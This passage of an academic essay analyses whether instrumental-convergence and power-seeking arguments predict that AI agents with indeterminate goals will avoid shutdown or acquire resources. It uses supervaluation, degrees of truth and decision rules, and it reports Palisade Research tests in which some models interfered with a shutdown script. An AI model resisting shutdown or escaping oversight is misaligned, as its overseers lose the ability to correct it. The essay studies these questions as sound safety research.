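Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion suggests that having a goal depends on how well a reward function fits an agent. If so, the admissible reward functions are those that belong to the best interpretations of the agent as a whole. An interpretation should fit what the agent does both in and outside training, make sense of what the agent appears to believe, and not be needlessly complicated.

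Requiring simplicity would exclude many permuted functions, but it isn't enough to exclude the ones that favour shutdown. A function that assigns 1 to being off and 0 to everything else is about as simple as a reward function can be. To exclude such functions, an interpreter needs evidence about what this agent cares about.

Thorstad gives an example in which such evidence is plentiful. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If he can also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), 18 of the 24 ways of permuting the four values favour a crime. Thorstad argues that having more crimes available hardly raises the chance that he would have turned out to be a criminal. His argument is about which values he could easily have had, but it is even more convincing when applied to admissibility, because no good interpretation of his life would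 admit any of those 18 functions. He may have no exact value for the harm of blackmail, but it is still supertrue that helping her is his best option.

He thinks the same could be true of an agent that prefers shutdown to harming people, if it is good at learning values and its training was reasonable. A good interpretation would then exclude the reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown, however many there are.

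### Evidence from trained models

For the language models that companies now train, we may not be able to exclude goals that are averse to acquisition or control, because developers try to instill similar goals. In the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic asks its Claude models to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight. If the training works even partly, some admissible functions for these models will assign lower reward to escaping oversight. But the constitution describes the goals Anthropic intends, and we can't assume that a model has them.

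Shutdown tests provide more direct evidence. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, several models sometimes interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they finished their tasks, while others let it run. If a model understood what it was doing, its interference counts against any reward function under which accepting shutdown always outweighs finishing the task. Functions with a smaller penalty for resisting shutdown remain possible. A model that lets the script run might value oversight, or it might expect a penalty for interfering.

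*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the most advanced models internally represent shutdown as undesirable. It describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic, not experimental, because they assume that the agent acquires some goal that fits its training. If the most advanced models have goals at all, it is too early to rule out either the reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown or the ones that favour accepting it. So "It avoids shutdown" is probably not supertrue (true under every admissible reward function) for these models in general, though it may be in particular situations.

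### Excluding goals by stipulation

Predicting that an agent will acquire resources is circular if the prediction depends on stipulating that no acquisition-averse goal is admissible. In the resource example, "acquiring is the only optimal choice" is supertrue exactly when every admissible weight is below 0.075, so excluding the other weights without evidence assumes the prediction.

The same exclusion can be legitimate if there is evidence for it. Suppose that on an earlier task the agent acquired 4 extra units to gain only 0.2. If that was optimal under every admissible function, and the penalty hasn't changed, then no admissible function gives the penalty a weight above 0.05. It is then supertrue that the agent should acquire 4 extra units to gain 0.3. We can check the earlier choice without knowing what is optimal now, so this argument isn't circular.

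Even if developers discarded every agent that refused to acquire what it needed, this need not eliminate penalizing goals, so it is a weaker argument for excluding them. In the resource example, an agent is both useful and restrained across a wide range of weights, so developers who discarded only the useless agents would keep many of the restrained ones.

A critic also can't show that a prediction is indeterminate merely by writing down a reward function that penalizes acquiring resources, because the facts about the agent may rule that function out. This is easy to overlook when the agent is imaginary and has no history. If a real agent had taken every resource it was offered, even when the resources did nothing for its task, the critic would have to explain why such a function still fits it.

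## What a majority of reward functions is worth

A prediction is indeterminate whether it holds under four of six admissible reward functions or only one. The two cases still seem different, since the first comes closer to holding under all six. If we could measure that closeness, a majority might be worth something even without unanimity.

### Degrees of truth

The philosopher and linguist Hans Kamp proposed such a measure in 1975, and David Lewis had made a similar suggestion in 1970. Kamp starts, as Fine does, from a language with gaps and all the acceptable ways of filling them. The online summary *Kamp (1975): Two Theories about Adjectives* lists what he adds, which is a probability measure on the sets of these completions. A sentence's degree of truth, as Kennedy explains in *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth* (2006), is the probability of the completions that make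 it true. For a set U of admissible reward functions and a measure m that gives the whole of U a weight of 1, we can write

$$\mathrm{degree}(S) = m\bigl(\{u \in U : S \text{ is true under } u\}\bigr).$$

If U contains the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 with equal weight, "it goes right" is true to degree 2/3 and "it goes left" to degree 1/3. Supertrue statements have degree 1. Degrees also preserve the logical relations between statements. "Its favourite is the cherry" and "its favourite is the apple" each have degree 1/3, but their conjunction has degree 0 because no function in U makes both true.

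Kamp doubted that degrees of truth could explain every comparison. He considered two accounts of what makes Smith cleverer than Jones. On the first, "Smith is clever" is true under every completion that makes "Jones is clever" true, and under some others too. On the second, "Smith is clever" has the higher degree of truth. If Smith is much better at mathematics but Jones is more quick-witted, the large gap in mathematics could give Smith the higher degree. The second account would then make it plainly true that Smith is cleverer, but the comparison seems unsettled. Kennedy reports that words like "clever", which cover several abilities, led Kamp to prefer the first account.

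The baker's two cakes raise the same difficulty. Even if 70 per cent of the admissible ways of weighing taste against time favour the slower cake, it doesn't follow that the slower cake serves his goal better, because he never settled on a weighting. A degree of 0.7 measures how widely the claim holds across U. We need a further argument to treat it as a reason to expect or choose anything.

### What would justify counting each function once?

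The degree also depends on the measure. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when they say "most" or describe orbit members as voting, they assume the counting measure, which gives every member of an orbit the same weight.

There is a good argument for this measure when nothing about the agent distinguishes one outcome from another. A measure that respects this symmetry must give a set of reward functions the same weight after we relabel the outcomes. Relabelling can turn any member of an orbit into any other member, so all of them must have equal weight.

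Symmetry doesn't tell us how to weigh one orbit against another, but for the theorems this doesn't matter. Let w_O be the weight of orbit O, and let s_O be the share of its members under which going right is at least as good as going left. A majority theorem with factor n puts every s_O at n/(n + 1) or more, so

$$\sum_O w_O\, s_O \;\ge\; \frac{n}{n+1}$$

however we divide the weight between orbits. This is a real advantage of proving the result for each orbit separately.

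The problem is with the premise, because almost any fact about what an agent wants breaks the symmetry between outcomes, and such facts seldom supply new weights. In the earlier resource example, acquiring is optimal when the penalty per unit, w, is below 0.075. Suppose the admissible penalties run from 0.05 to 0.1. If equal ranges of w have equal weight, acquiring is optimal to degree 1/2. But we could describe the same goals by 1/w, the number of units whose total penalty cancels one point of task value. Then the range is 10 to 20, and acquiring is optimal above 13⅓. If equal ranges of 1/w have equal weight, the degree is 2/3. The agent is the same under both descriptions, and "acquiring is the only optimal choice" is indeterminate under both.

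### Unknown goals and unsettled goals

A measure is much easier to justify when it represents somebody's uncertainty about a definite goal. Turner and colleagues describe people who will deploy a system in a known environment without knowing exactly what extra rewards shaped its training, and people reasoning about future agents whose details nobody knows yet. In both cases, the agent has, or will have, a particular reward function, and a distribution over reward functions represents beliefs about which one it is. The same applies to Tarsney's random agent, whose utility function is drawn in a way that treats all outcomes alike.

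A majority of reward functions can also describe a population of machines. If a factory makes 600 machines, 100 with each arrangement of the rewards 10, 5 and 0, going right is optimal for 400 of them. Someone who comes across one of these machines and knows nothing else about it should think there is a 2/3 chance that going right is optimal for it.

Both uses need evidence that the goals are spread in roughly this way. Turner and colleagues argue that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also think designers may find it hard to specify the orbit members that don't favour harmful power-seeking.

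We can estimate how much the designers' efforts matter. Suppose the designers want an agent that ranks being off first, and they succeed with probability p. If they fail, the agent is equally likely to have any arrangement of the rewards. With one way of being off, n other outcomes and no equal rewards, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is

$$(1-p)\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With two fruits, avoiding shutdown is optimal for less than half of the agents once p, the designers' success rate, is above 1/4. With 500 other outcomes, p has to be above 0.499, and a success rate of 1/2 is enough for any number of outcomes. However, if designers succeed nine times in ten and n is 500, avoiding shutdown is still optimal for about a tenth of the agents, including nearly every agent they got wrong. We can't learn from the count how often designers fail, but we can use it to predict what their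 failures would be like, provided that those failures are spread evenly over the orbit.

None of this applies to a single agent whose goal is indeterminate. If all six arrangements are admissible for the agent, there is no hidden fact about which one is its goal, so there is nothing to assign a probability of 2/3 to. We could never settle a bet that the agent's real favourite is a fruit, however much we learned about the agent.

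A bet on what the agent will do can be settled, because the agent eventually goes left or right. But the odds should depend on how an agent with an unsettled goal comes to act. If the agent picks one of the six functions with equal chances and acts on that function, the probability that it goes right is 2/3, and the chances in the pick justify this figure. If the agent instead stays where it is whenever its goal leaves the choice open, the probability is zero, even though "it goes right" is still true to degree 2/3.

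### Two readings of "most"

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asks what we could learn about an agent from a majority over permutations, and distinguishes an internal reading from an external one.

On the internal reading, the majority claim is about how a particular agent will behave, given its own beliefs about what is rewarding. Thorstad finds this puzzling, since the agent maximizes expected reward by the beliefs it has. For example, suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that the rewards for off, cherry and apple are (10, 5, 0) and 10 per cent confident that they are (0, 10, 5). The expected rewards are 9, 5.5 and 0.5, so it should go left. Most permutations of its beliefs would favour going right, but the agent doesn't have those beliefs, and the calculation already includes any uncertainty it has.

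In his 2026 paper, Thorstad calls this problem motivational inertness. The shutdown-seeking agent from his earlier example has the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), where the first number is for being shut down and the last is for a state in the right-hand room. Swapping these two numbers gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), which favours the right-hand room, but the swapped values play no part in the agent's psychology.

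On the external reading, the majority indicates how easily an agent could have had a different goal. An agent that seeks shutdown seems to do so by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment would probably have given it one of the many permuted goals under which it would avoid shutdown. If so, we should expect many agents trained in similar ways to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this reading relies on designer neutrality, his term for assuming almost nothing about the people who build an agent. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. A theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

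Indeterminacy adds a third reading, which Thorstad doesn't discuss. If there is no fact about which of several permuted functions is the agent's goal, they are all acceptable descriptions of the goal it actually has, rather than beliefs or goals it might have had. The charge of inertness therefore doesn't apply to them. But the minority that favours shutdown then describes the agent just as well as the majority does, so the majority's size gives it no priority over the exceptions.

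### Could designers easily have produced the permuted goals?

The external reading would be much more persuasive if training often produced permuted goals, and some cases look like this. Thorstad himself describes several. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value collecting keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is close to swapping the values of two outcomes. Another agent, which learned to harvest trees where there were many of them, kept chopping as fast as possible in new environments until the trees were gone.

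Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen and that some will escape detection. He replies that they involve very simple systems and fall far short of the errors that would lead an agent to disempower humanity. He expects them to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is evidence that such a model can recognize the relevant reasons, but weaker evidence about what it would do when acting on its own for a long time, because a system can describe a reason correctly without acting on it.

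How easily two values can be exchanged seems to depend on how sharply training distinguishes them. Keys and chests almost always went together in training, so the rewards did little to distinguish them. But nearly every upbringing sharply distinguishes helping an old lady from robbing her, as in Thorstad's earlier example, so those values are much harder to exchange.

It is less clear that being on and being off belong with helping and robbing. Suppose that an agent finishes its task in every training episode, and the episode then ends in the same way whether or not anyone switches the agent off. Exchanging the values of "finished and off" and "finished and still running" would make no difference to how well the agent did in training. Krakovna and Kramar's result about training-compatible goals relies on this kind of freedom. Designers could easily have produced either goal, at least if nothing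 else in the agent's training bears on the matter. In that case the reply to Thorstad succeeds for these two outcomes only. It gives us no reason to weigh all the permutations equally, because some of them exchange outcomes that training did separate.

### Five ways of being off

Even if every permutation were equally easy to produce, we would still have to decide what to permute. Thorstad's Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, shows how much this choice matters. For a small version, suppose that in the fruit example, going left lets the agent choose between five permanent sleep modes, while going right still leads to the cherry or the apple.

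There are now seven outcomes, which can be ranked in 5,040 ways if their rewards are all different. A sleep mode comes first in 3,600 of these rankings and a fruit in 1,440, so the majority of 4 to 2 for going right has become a majority of 5 to 2 for going left.

| | One off-state, two fruits | Five off-states, two fruits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each orbit that favours right | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| Share of each orbit that favours left | 1/3 | 5/7 |
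| "It goes right", if U contains the whole orbit | indeterminate | indeterminate |

The unanimity verdict is the same in both columns, because some admissible function ranks an off-state first and another ranks a fruit first. As with the useless buttons earlier, splitting the off-state into modes also doesn't change a supertrue prediction, as long as the agent's goal doesn't depend on which mode it is in.

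Thorstad thinks that defenders of the theorems lose most of their results once they reply that a sophisticated agent would value such similar states similarly. The reply may cost them less than he suggests. Suppose an observer gives probability q to the agent's treating the five sleep modes as a single outcome, and otherwise expects it to value them independently. With no other information, the probability that going left is optimal is

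$$\frac{q}{3} + (1-q)\,\frac{5}{7},$$

which is below one half when q is above 9/16. An observer who is fairly confident that the agent sees no difference between sleep modes can therefore still expect it to go right. The count still does some work in this calculation. But its direction depends on q, which is a judgement about the agent, and we can't read that off a map of the environment.

### Randomly chosen desires

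Gallow asks what a majority amounts to if we know as little as possible about an agent's goal. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires assign a number to each complete way the world could be, and he draws these numbers at random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected number, the probabilities are symmetric around that expectation, and knowing the numbers for some worlds gives no information about the numbers for the rest.

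He proves that, for any two acts in a single decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This limits how confidently we can predict its choice. An act is best only if the agent prefers it to every alternative. Since the agent has only a 50 per cent chance of preferring it to any particular alternative, no act is ever more than 50 per cent likely to be best.

Some acts are still more likely to be best than others. If the desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the agent's expected utility for act A has a standard deviation of

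$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, and smaller for an act that might lead to many different worlds. Averaging over many worlds mixes ones the agent likes with ones it dislikes, so the act's expected utility stays close to the middle, and an act close to the middle seldom comes first. Random desires therefore favour acts that leave less to chance.

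The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. We get the same figures for acts with one certain result, two equally likely results and four equally likely results, respectively. Gallow also proves that if each possible world includes the act that led to it, each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

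Gallow finds two further biases when the agent makes a series of choices. One is towards keeping its desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between a and b, and that changing its desires now would make it choose a. It then compares getting a with changed desires to getting the better of a and b with its present desires. Two of these three outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if the values of all three come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three, as often as it would choose one of two fruits over a single off-state.

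The other bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. In a game that Gallow describes, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and the same assumptions, the first prize is the best one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day with 90 per cent probability.

This can be a strong effect, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that settles on a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal, because so many plans begin by playing.

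Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that creating a superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. For instance, eliminating humanity might leave less to chance afterwards, but a plan to do it would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

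### Plans and first moves

Gallow also concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds to choices that promote the agent's survival, intelligence or resources. One reply is that his even odds apply to complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about the first steps that many plans share. In the fruit example, the agent has three plans: switch off, get the cherry or get the apple. Each plan is as likely as not to be better than any other, but going right is optimal for two-thirds of the goals because two of the plans begin that way. Similarly, nearly all the best plans in some environment might begin by improving the agent's technology, even if no plan had better than even odds against any other.

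The reply is correct about what even odds between plans leave open, but whether acquiring something early is the best first move for most goals depends on further assumptions, as the following case shows. Suppose an agent has ten days to move a marker along a line. Each day it can move the marker one step left, move it one step right or leave it where it is. On the first day only, it can instead build a machine that makes its moves ten steps long for the remaining nine days. The machine lets the agent move the marker farther but gives it no more options per day.

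| What the agent's goal is about | Share of goals for which building is optimal |
|---|---|
| the full history, with every history valued independently | 1/4 |
| the final position and whether it built the machine, each combination valued independently | 19/40 |
| the final position, with value rising steadily in one direction | all |

In the first row, each of the four first moves leads to the same number of histories, so building has no advantage. In the second, the agent can reach 19 final positions with the machine and 21 without it, so not building is better for a slight majority of goals. In the third, the agent can move the marker 90 steps in its preferred direction with the machine and only 10 without it, so building is better whichever direction that is.

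The third kind of goal violates Gallow's condition that the values of different worlds are independent, and so do most goals we can describe. An agent that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will usually like a world with a thousand and one about as much. Critics of his conclusion therefore have good reason to expect early acquisition to be valuable for many realistic goals. But their case depends on how values vary across similar outcomes, and a count over unstructured goals does not support it. If every admissible function for an agent has the form in the third row, "it builds the machine" is supertrue and an observer doesn't need a majority. If the facts about the agent leave all three forms open, the share of goals that favour building could be a quarter, just under half or all, depending on which form we count.

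## From what is optimal under every goal to what the agent does

Even if going right is the only optimal choice for an agent's goal, we need a premise connecting that goal to the agent's choices to predict that it will go right. For an agent with one definite reward function, the usual premise is that it maximizes expected utility. Tarsney adopts this premise but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption".

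We can't simply apply this premise to an agent with an indeterminate goal. Suppose the admissible functions are (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10), and the agent has reached the fork, where it must take one fruit. Each fruit is suboptimal under one of the functions, so whichever it takes, it is indeterminate whether the agent chose what was optimal for its goal. Such an agent can't determinately optimize at every step, so we need a weaker standard for what it may choose.

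### Two standards of permissible choice

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, requires an agent to choose an option that is best under at least one permissible way of evaluating the options. He calls such an option E-admissible, where "E" stands for expectation. Choosing it doesn't commit the agent to the view that it is best under every permissible evaluation.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, starts from the fact that agents may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. His standard allows any maximal option, meaning one to which the agent determinately prefers no available alternative. For a set U of admissible functions, we can write the two standards as follows:

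$$a \text{ is E-admissible if, for some } u \in U, \text{ every option } b \text{ has } u(a) \ge u(b);$$

$$a \text{ is maximal if, for every option } b, \text{ some } u \in U \text{ has } u(a) \ge u(b).$$

As Bradley points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, E-admissibility and maximality differ mainly in the order of "some" and "every". An E-admissible option does at least as well as all the alternatives under a single function, whereas for a maximal option that function may be different for each alternative.

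Suppose the admissible functions are (4, 10, 0) and (4, 0, 10), so off is worth 4 under both, and each fruit is worth 10 under one and 0 under the other. A fruit is best under each function, so "going right is the only optimal choice" is supertrue and off is not E-admissible. But off is maximal, because neither fruit is better than off under both functions, so the agent may still go left under Sen's standard.

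Off is no longer maximal if the agent can go right and toss a fair coin between the fruits. This plan is worth 5 on average under both functions, so the agent determinately prefers it to off. But if off is worth 6, no coin, fair or biased, makes going right worth more than off under both functions. A coin that gives the cherry with probability p is worth 10p under one function and 10(1 − p) under the other. These values add up to 10, so they can't both be above 6.

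### Which standard fits an indeterminate goal?

Bradley prefers maximality, partly because E-admissibility violates a plausible consistency rule. If you would choose steak when the only alternative is fish, and also when it is chicken, it seems you should be willing to choose steak when all three are on the menu. In the fruit example, E-admissibility permits off when the only alternative is the cherry, and also when it is the apple, but not when both fruits are available.

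This seems to be the right result for an indeterminate goal, because an agent that chooses off when it could have had either fruit makes a mistake no matter how we make its goal precise.

Levi has a different objection, that maximality ignores how much better or worse the options are. He imagines a person who can accept one of two bets or decline both. One bet wins $55 if a certain hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Every probability for the hypothesis is permissible. Whatever the probability, at least one bet has an expected value of $5 or more, so declining is never best. If the bets instead win $45 and lose $55, declining is best when the probability is close to one half. Maximality permits declining in both cases, because it considers only which of two options is better, not by how much.

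Sen's standard is more natural for an agent whose preferences are incomplete rather than indeterminate, but *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) objects that the standard makes hard choices look too easy. In Sophie's choice, a Nazi guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. If she can't rank the options, both are maximal, so Sen's standard implies that she has a rationally justified choice, which many people find hard to accept.

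### Are averages of admissible functions admissible?

On Levi's theory, as *Optimization and Beyond* describes it, every weighted average of permissible functions is also permissible. When off is worth 4, this doesn't change the agent's first move, because the equal average is (4, 5, 5) and any other weighting makes one of the fruits worth more than 5. When off is worth 6, however, off is E-admissible, because it ranks first under the equal average, as we saw earlier, and under every other weighting that gives each function between 40 and 60 per cent.

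Whether to include averages seems to depend on where the indeterminacy comes from. Suppose the baker's plain sponge scores 10 for speed and 0 for taste, his slow cake scores 0 and 10, and a third cake scores 6 for both. If the facts fit both his caring only about speed and his caring only about taste, it would be odd if they didn't also fit his caring equally about both. With equal weights, the third cake is best, because it averages 6 and the others average 5.

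In CoinRun, by contrast, it may be indeterminate which of two separate aims the agent has, getting the coin or moving right. An average of these aims describes an agent that would trade some chance of the coin for some distance. The facts might rule out such trade-offs even if they don't determine which aim the agent has. Williams likewise says that his account of choice under indeterminacy is opposed to compromise.

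The question is especially important for permutation-closed sets. For example, the average of the six arrangements of the rewards 10, 5 and 0 is (5, 5, 5), which makes every choice optimal. If this average is admissible, no action is the only optimal choice under every admissible reward function.

The fruit-buying robot from earlier is in a better position by interiority when it is on than when it is off, and staying on is its only optimal choice under each of the six arrangements. But if it stays on and buys cherries, the result is worth 8.5, 5 or 1.5, depending on where cherries rank, while being off is always worth 5. No other plan does better than being off under all six arrangements either, because every plan's value averages 5 across them. The robot therefore doesn't determinately prefer any particular plan to being off, so Sen's standard permits it to let itself be switched off.

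Levi's and Sen's standards agree if averages of admissible reward functions are also admissible and the agent can randomize between options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues credit this result to Peter Walley in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, and show that the standards can disagree if the set of functions lacks part of its boundary. Their work concerns sets of probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for weights on reward functions.

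They also discuss a more cautious rule, which chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value. In one of their examples, one bet pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a second bet pays the reverse, and a third option always pays 0.4. The event's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the expected value of each bet could be as low as 0.25. The cautious rule therefore selects the third option, which is the only one that E-admissibility excludes.

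The table applies all three rules to the agent with two fruits. It assumes that the agent compares complete plans, such as "go right and take the cherry".

| The agent chooses | If off is worth 4 | If off is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| a plan that is best under one of the two functions | right | right |
| the same, with averages also admissible | right | either way |
| a maximal plan | either way | either way |
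| the same, with coin tosses also available | right | either way |
| the plan with the highest worst-case value | left | left |
| the same, with coin tosses also available | right | left |

The agent's goal is the same in every row except the one that adds averages, so its first move depends heavily on how it chooses and whether it can randomize. Levi thinks agents facing real decisions can rarely choose every random mixture of their options. Bradley asks why a mixture the agent can't choose should count against an available option.

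### Who controls the later choice?

Another difficulty, which the table leaves out, is that the agent chooses only between left and right at the starting point. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options. If going right counts as one option worth 10 under both functions, both standards require it, even when off is worth 6.

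But no plan is worth 10 under both functions. The figure of 10 comes from Tarsney's way of valuing a position, which assumes that the agent will keep maximizing the same utility function. The value of going right under each function therefore assumes that the agent will maximize that function at the fork, and the agent can't maximize both there.

Williams notes that Alpha can't do something indeterminate between paying and refusing. Similarly, the agent at the fork will take a particular fruit, even if there is no fact about which fruit its goal ranks first. Let p be the probability that it takes the cherry, and let t be the value of off. Going right is then better than going left under both functions only if

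$$10p > t \quad \text{and} \quad 10(1-p) > t.$$

With t = 4, p must be between 0.4 and 0.6, and with t = 6, no value of p works. Even with t = 4, if the agent will take the cherry nine times in ten, going right is worth 9 under one reward function and only 1 under the other.

### Settling the goal, keeping it open or leaving it to chance

An agent that adopts one of the two functions before its first move and sticks to it goes right whether off is worth 4 or 6. Williams calls one version of this mind-making, in which an agent that has to act makes a genuine judgement about the unsettled question, though on an arbitrary basis. We don't need to know which function the agent will adopt, only that it won't adopt an average such as (6, 5, 5).

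An agent might have a reason to settle its goal in this way. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses an argument that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves to complete those preferences. The argument treats the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function, that can make contracts with one another. In the fruit example, one subagent wants the cherry and the other wants the apple. If switching off is worth 4, both gain by agreeing to go right and toss a coin, which is worth 5 to each. If switching off is worth 6, both would do worse under that agreement.

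More generally, suppose the agent adopts the cherry-first function with probability p and the apple-first function otherwise. This is worth 10p by one of the original functions and 10(1 − p) by the other, the same as a coin toss at the fork with those odds. At least one of these values is 5 or less, so when off is worth 6, the agent doesn't determinately prefer any way of settling its goal to being off. The argument from mutual gain therefore gives the agent no reason to settle its goal, though it might still do so for some other reason.

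An agent could also remain unsettled between the two functions but make sure that its later choices don't conflict with its earlier ones, which Williams describes as a kind of bookkeeping. Levi's two bets, which each win $55 or lose $45, show why this can matter. Suppose someone offers them to the agent one after the other. The agent is permitted to decline each bet when it considers that bet alone. But if it declines both it gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have earned it $10 whether or not the hypothesis was true. Levi replies that an agent that expects both offers should consider them together.

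If the agent with two fruits plans in this way and follows Levi's standard without averages, it goes right with a particular fruit in mind and then takes that fruit. Under Sen's standard, it may go left.

The prediction changes if the agent expects to toss a fair coin at the fork. It should then go right if off is worth 4 and left if off is worth 6. When off is worth 6, "going right is the only optimal choice" is supertrue if we assume the agent controls its later choice, but superfalse if we account for how it will actually behave later.

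### Premises that support a prediction

Suppose that every complete plan that is best under an admissible function begins by going right. The agent will then go right if three further premises hold:

- It chooses a complete plan that is best under at least one admissible function.
- It can rely on itself to carry out that plan.
- It correctly identifies which plans are best and acts accordingly.

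The main argument for the premise that the agent chooses a best plan is that any other choice is a mistake under every admissible reward function. But this argument is about what the agent should do, and a trained system might instead follow the cautious rule or no consistent rule.

We could test this premise on copies of a program by adapting a thought experiment from Williams, who imagines offering the same choice to many duplicates of Alpha, or to one Alpha whose memory is wiped each time. If identical copies all went right but split between the cherry and the apple, that would fit Levi's standard. If some went left when off was worth only 4, that would count against it. Copies that switched from right to left when the value of off rose above 5 would be acting as if they expected a coin toss at the fork, or as if their goal were the equal average.

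Williams holds that a rational agent's arbitrary choices constrain its later ones, which supports the premise that the agent can rely on itself. Carrying out the plan also never requires the agent to choose something determinately worse. If it went right intending to take the cherry, taking the cherry is still best under at least one admissible function when it reaches the fork. But the same is true of switching to the apple, so the agent's goal doesn't require it to follow the plan. The premise therefore depends on a separate disposition to stick to plans. An agent that completes long tasks probably has some such disposition, though it may not extend to choices that its task leaves open.

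The premise about identifying the best plans is more plausible for capable agents in simple environments than for learned policies in complicated ones. We can weaken it by supposing only that the agent chooses a plan whose value is within ε of the best under some admissible function. The agent still goes right if, under every admissible function, the value of the best plan on the right exceeds the value of off by more than ε. If off is worth 6, the margin is 4, so the agent can make fairly large errors and still go right. If off is worth 9.9, going right is still the only optimal choice, but the margin is only 0.1, so a small error could lead the agent to go left.

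In some cases we don't need to know how the agent chooses between plans or whether it will stick to one. If the admissible functions are (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10), each fruit is worth at least 5 under both, while off is worth nothing. Levi's standard, Sen's standard and the cautious rule all select going right, and going right is still the better move even if the agent will toss a coin at the fork. We need only assume that the agent recognizes that both fruits are better than off and acts on this.
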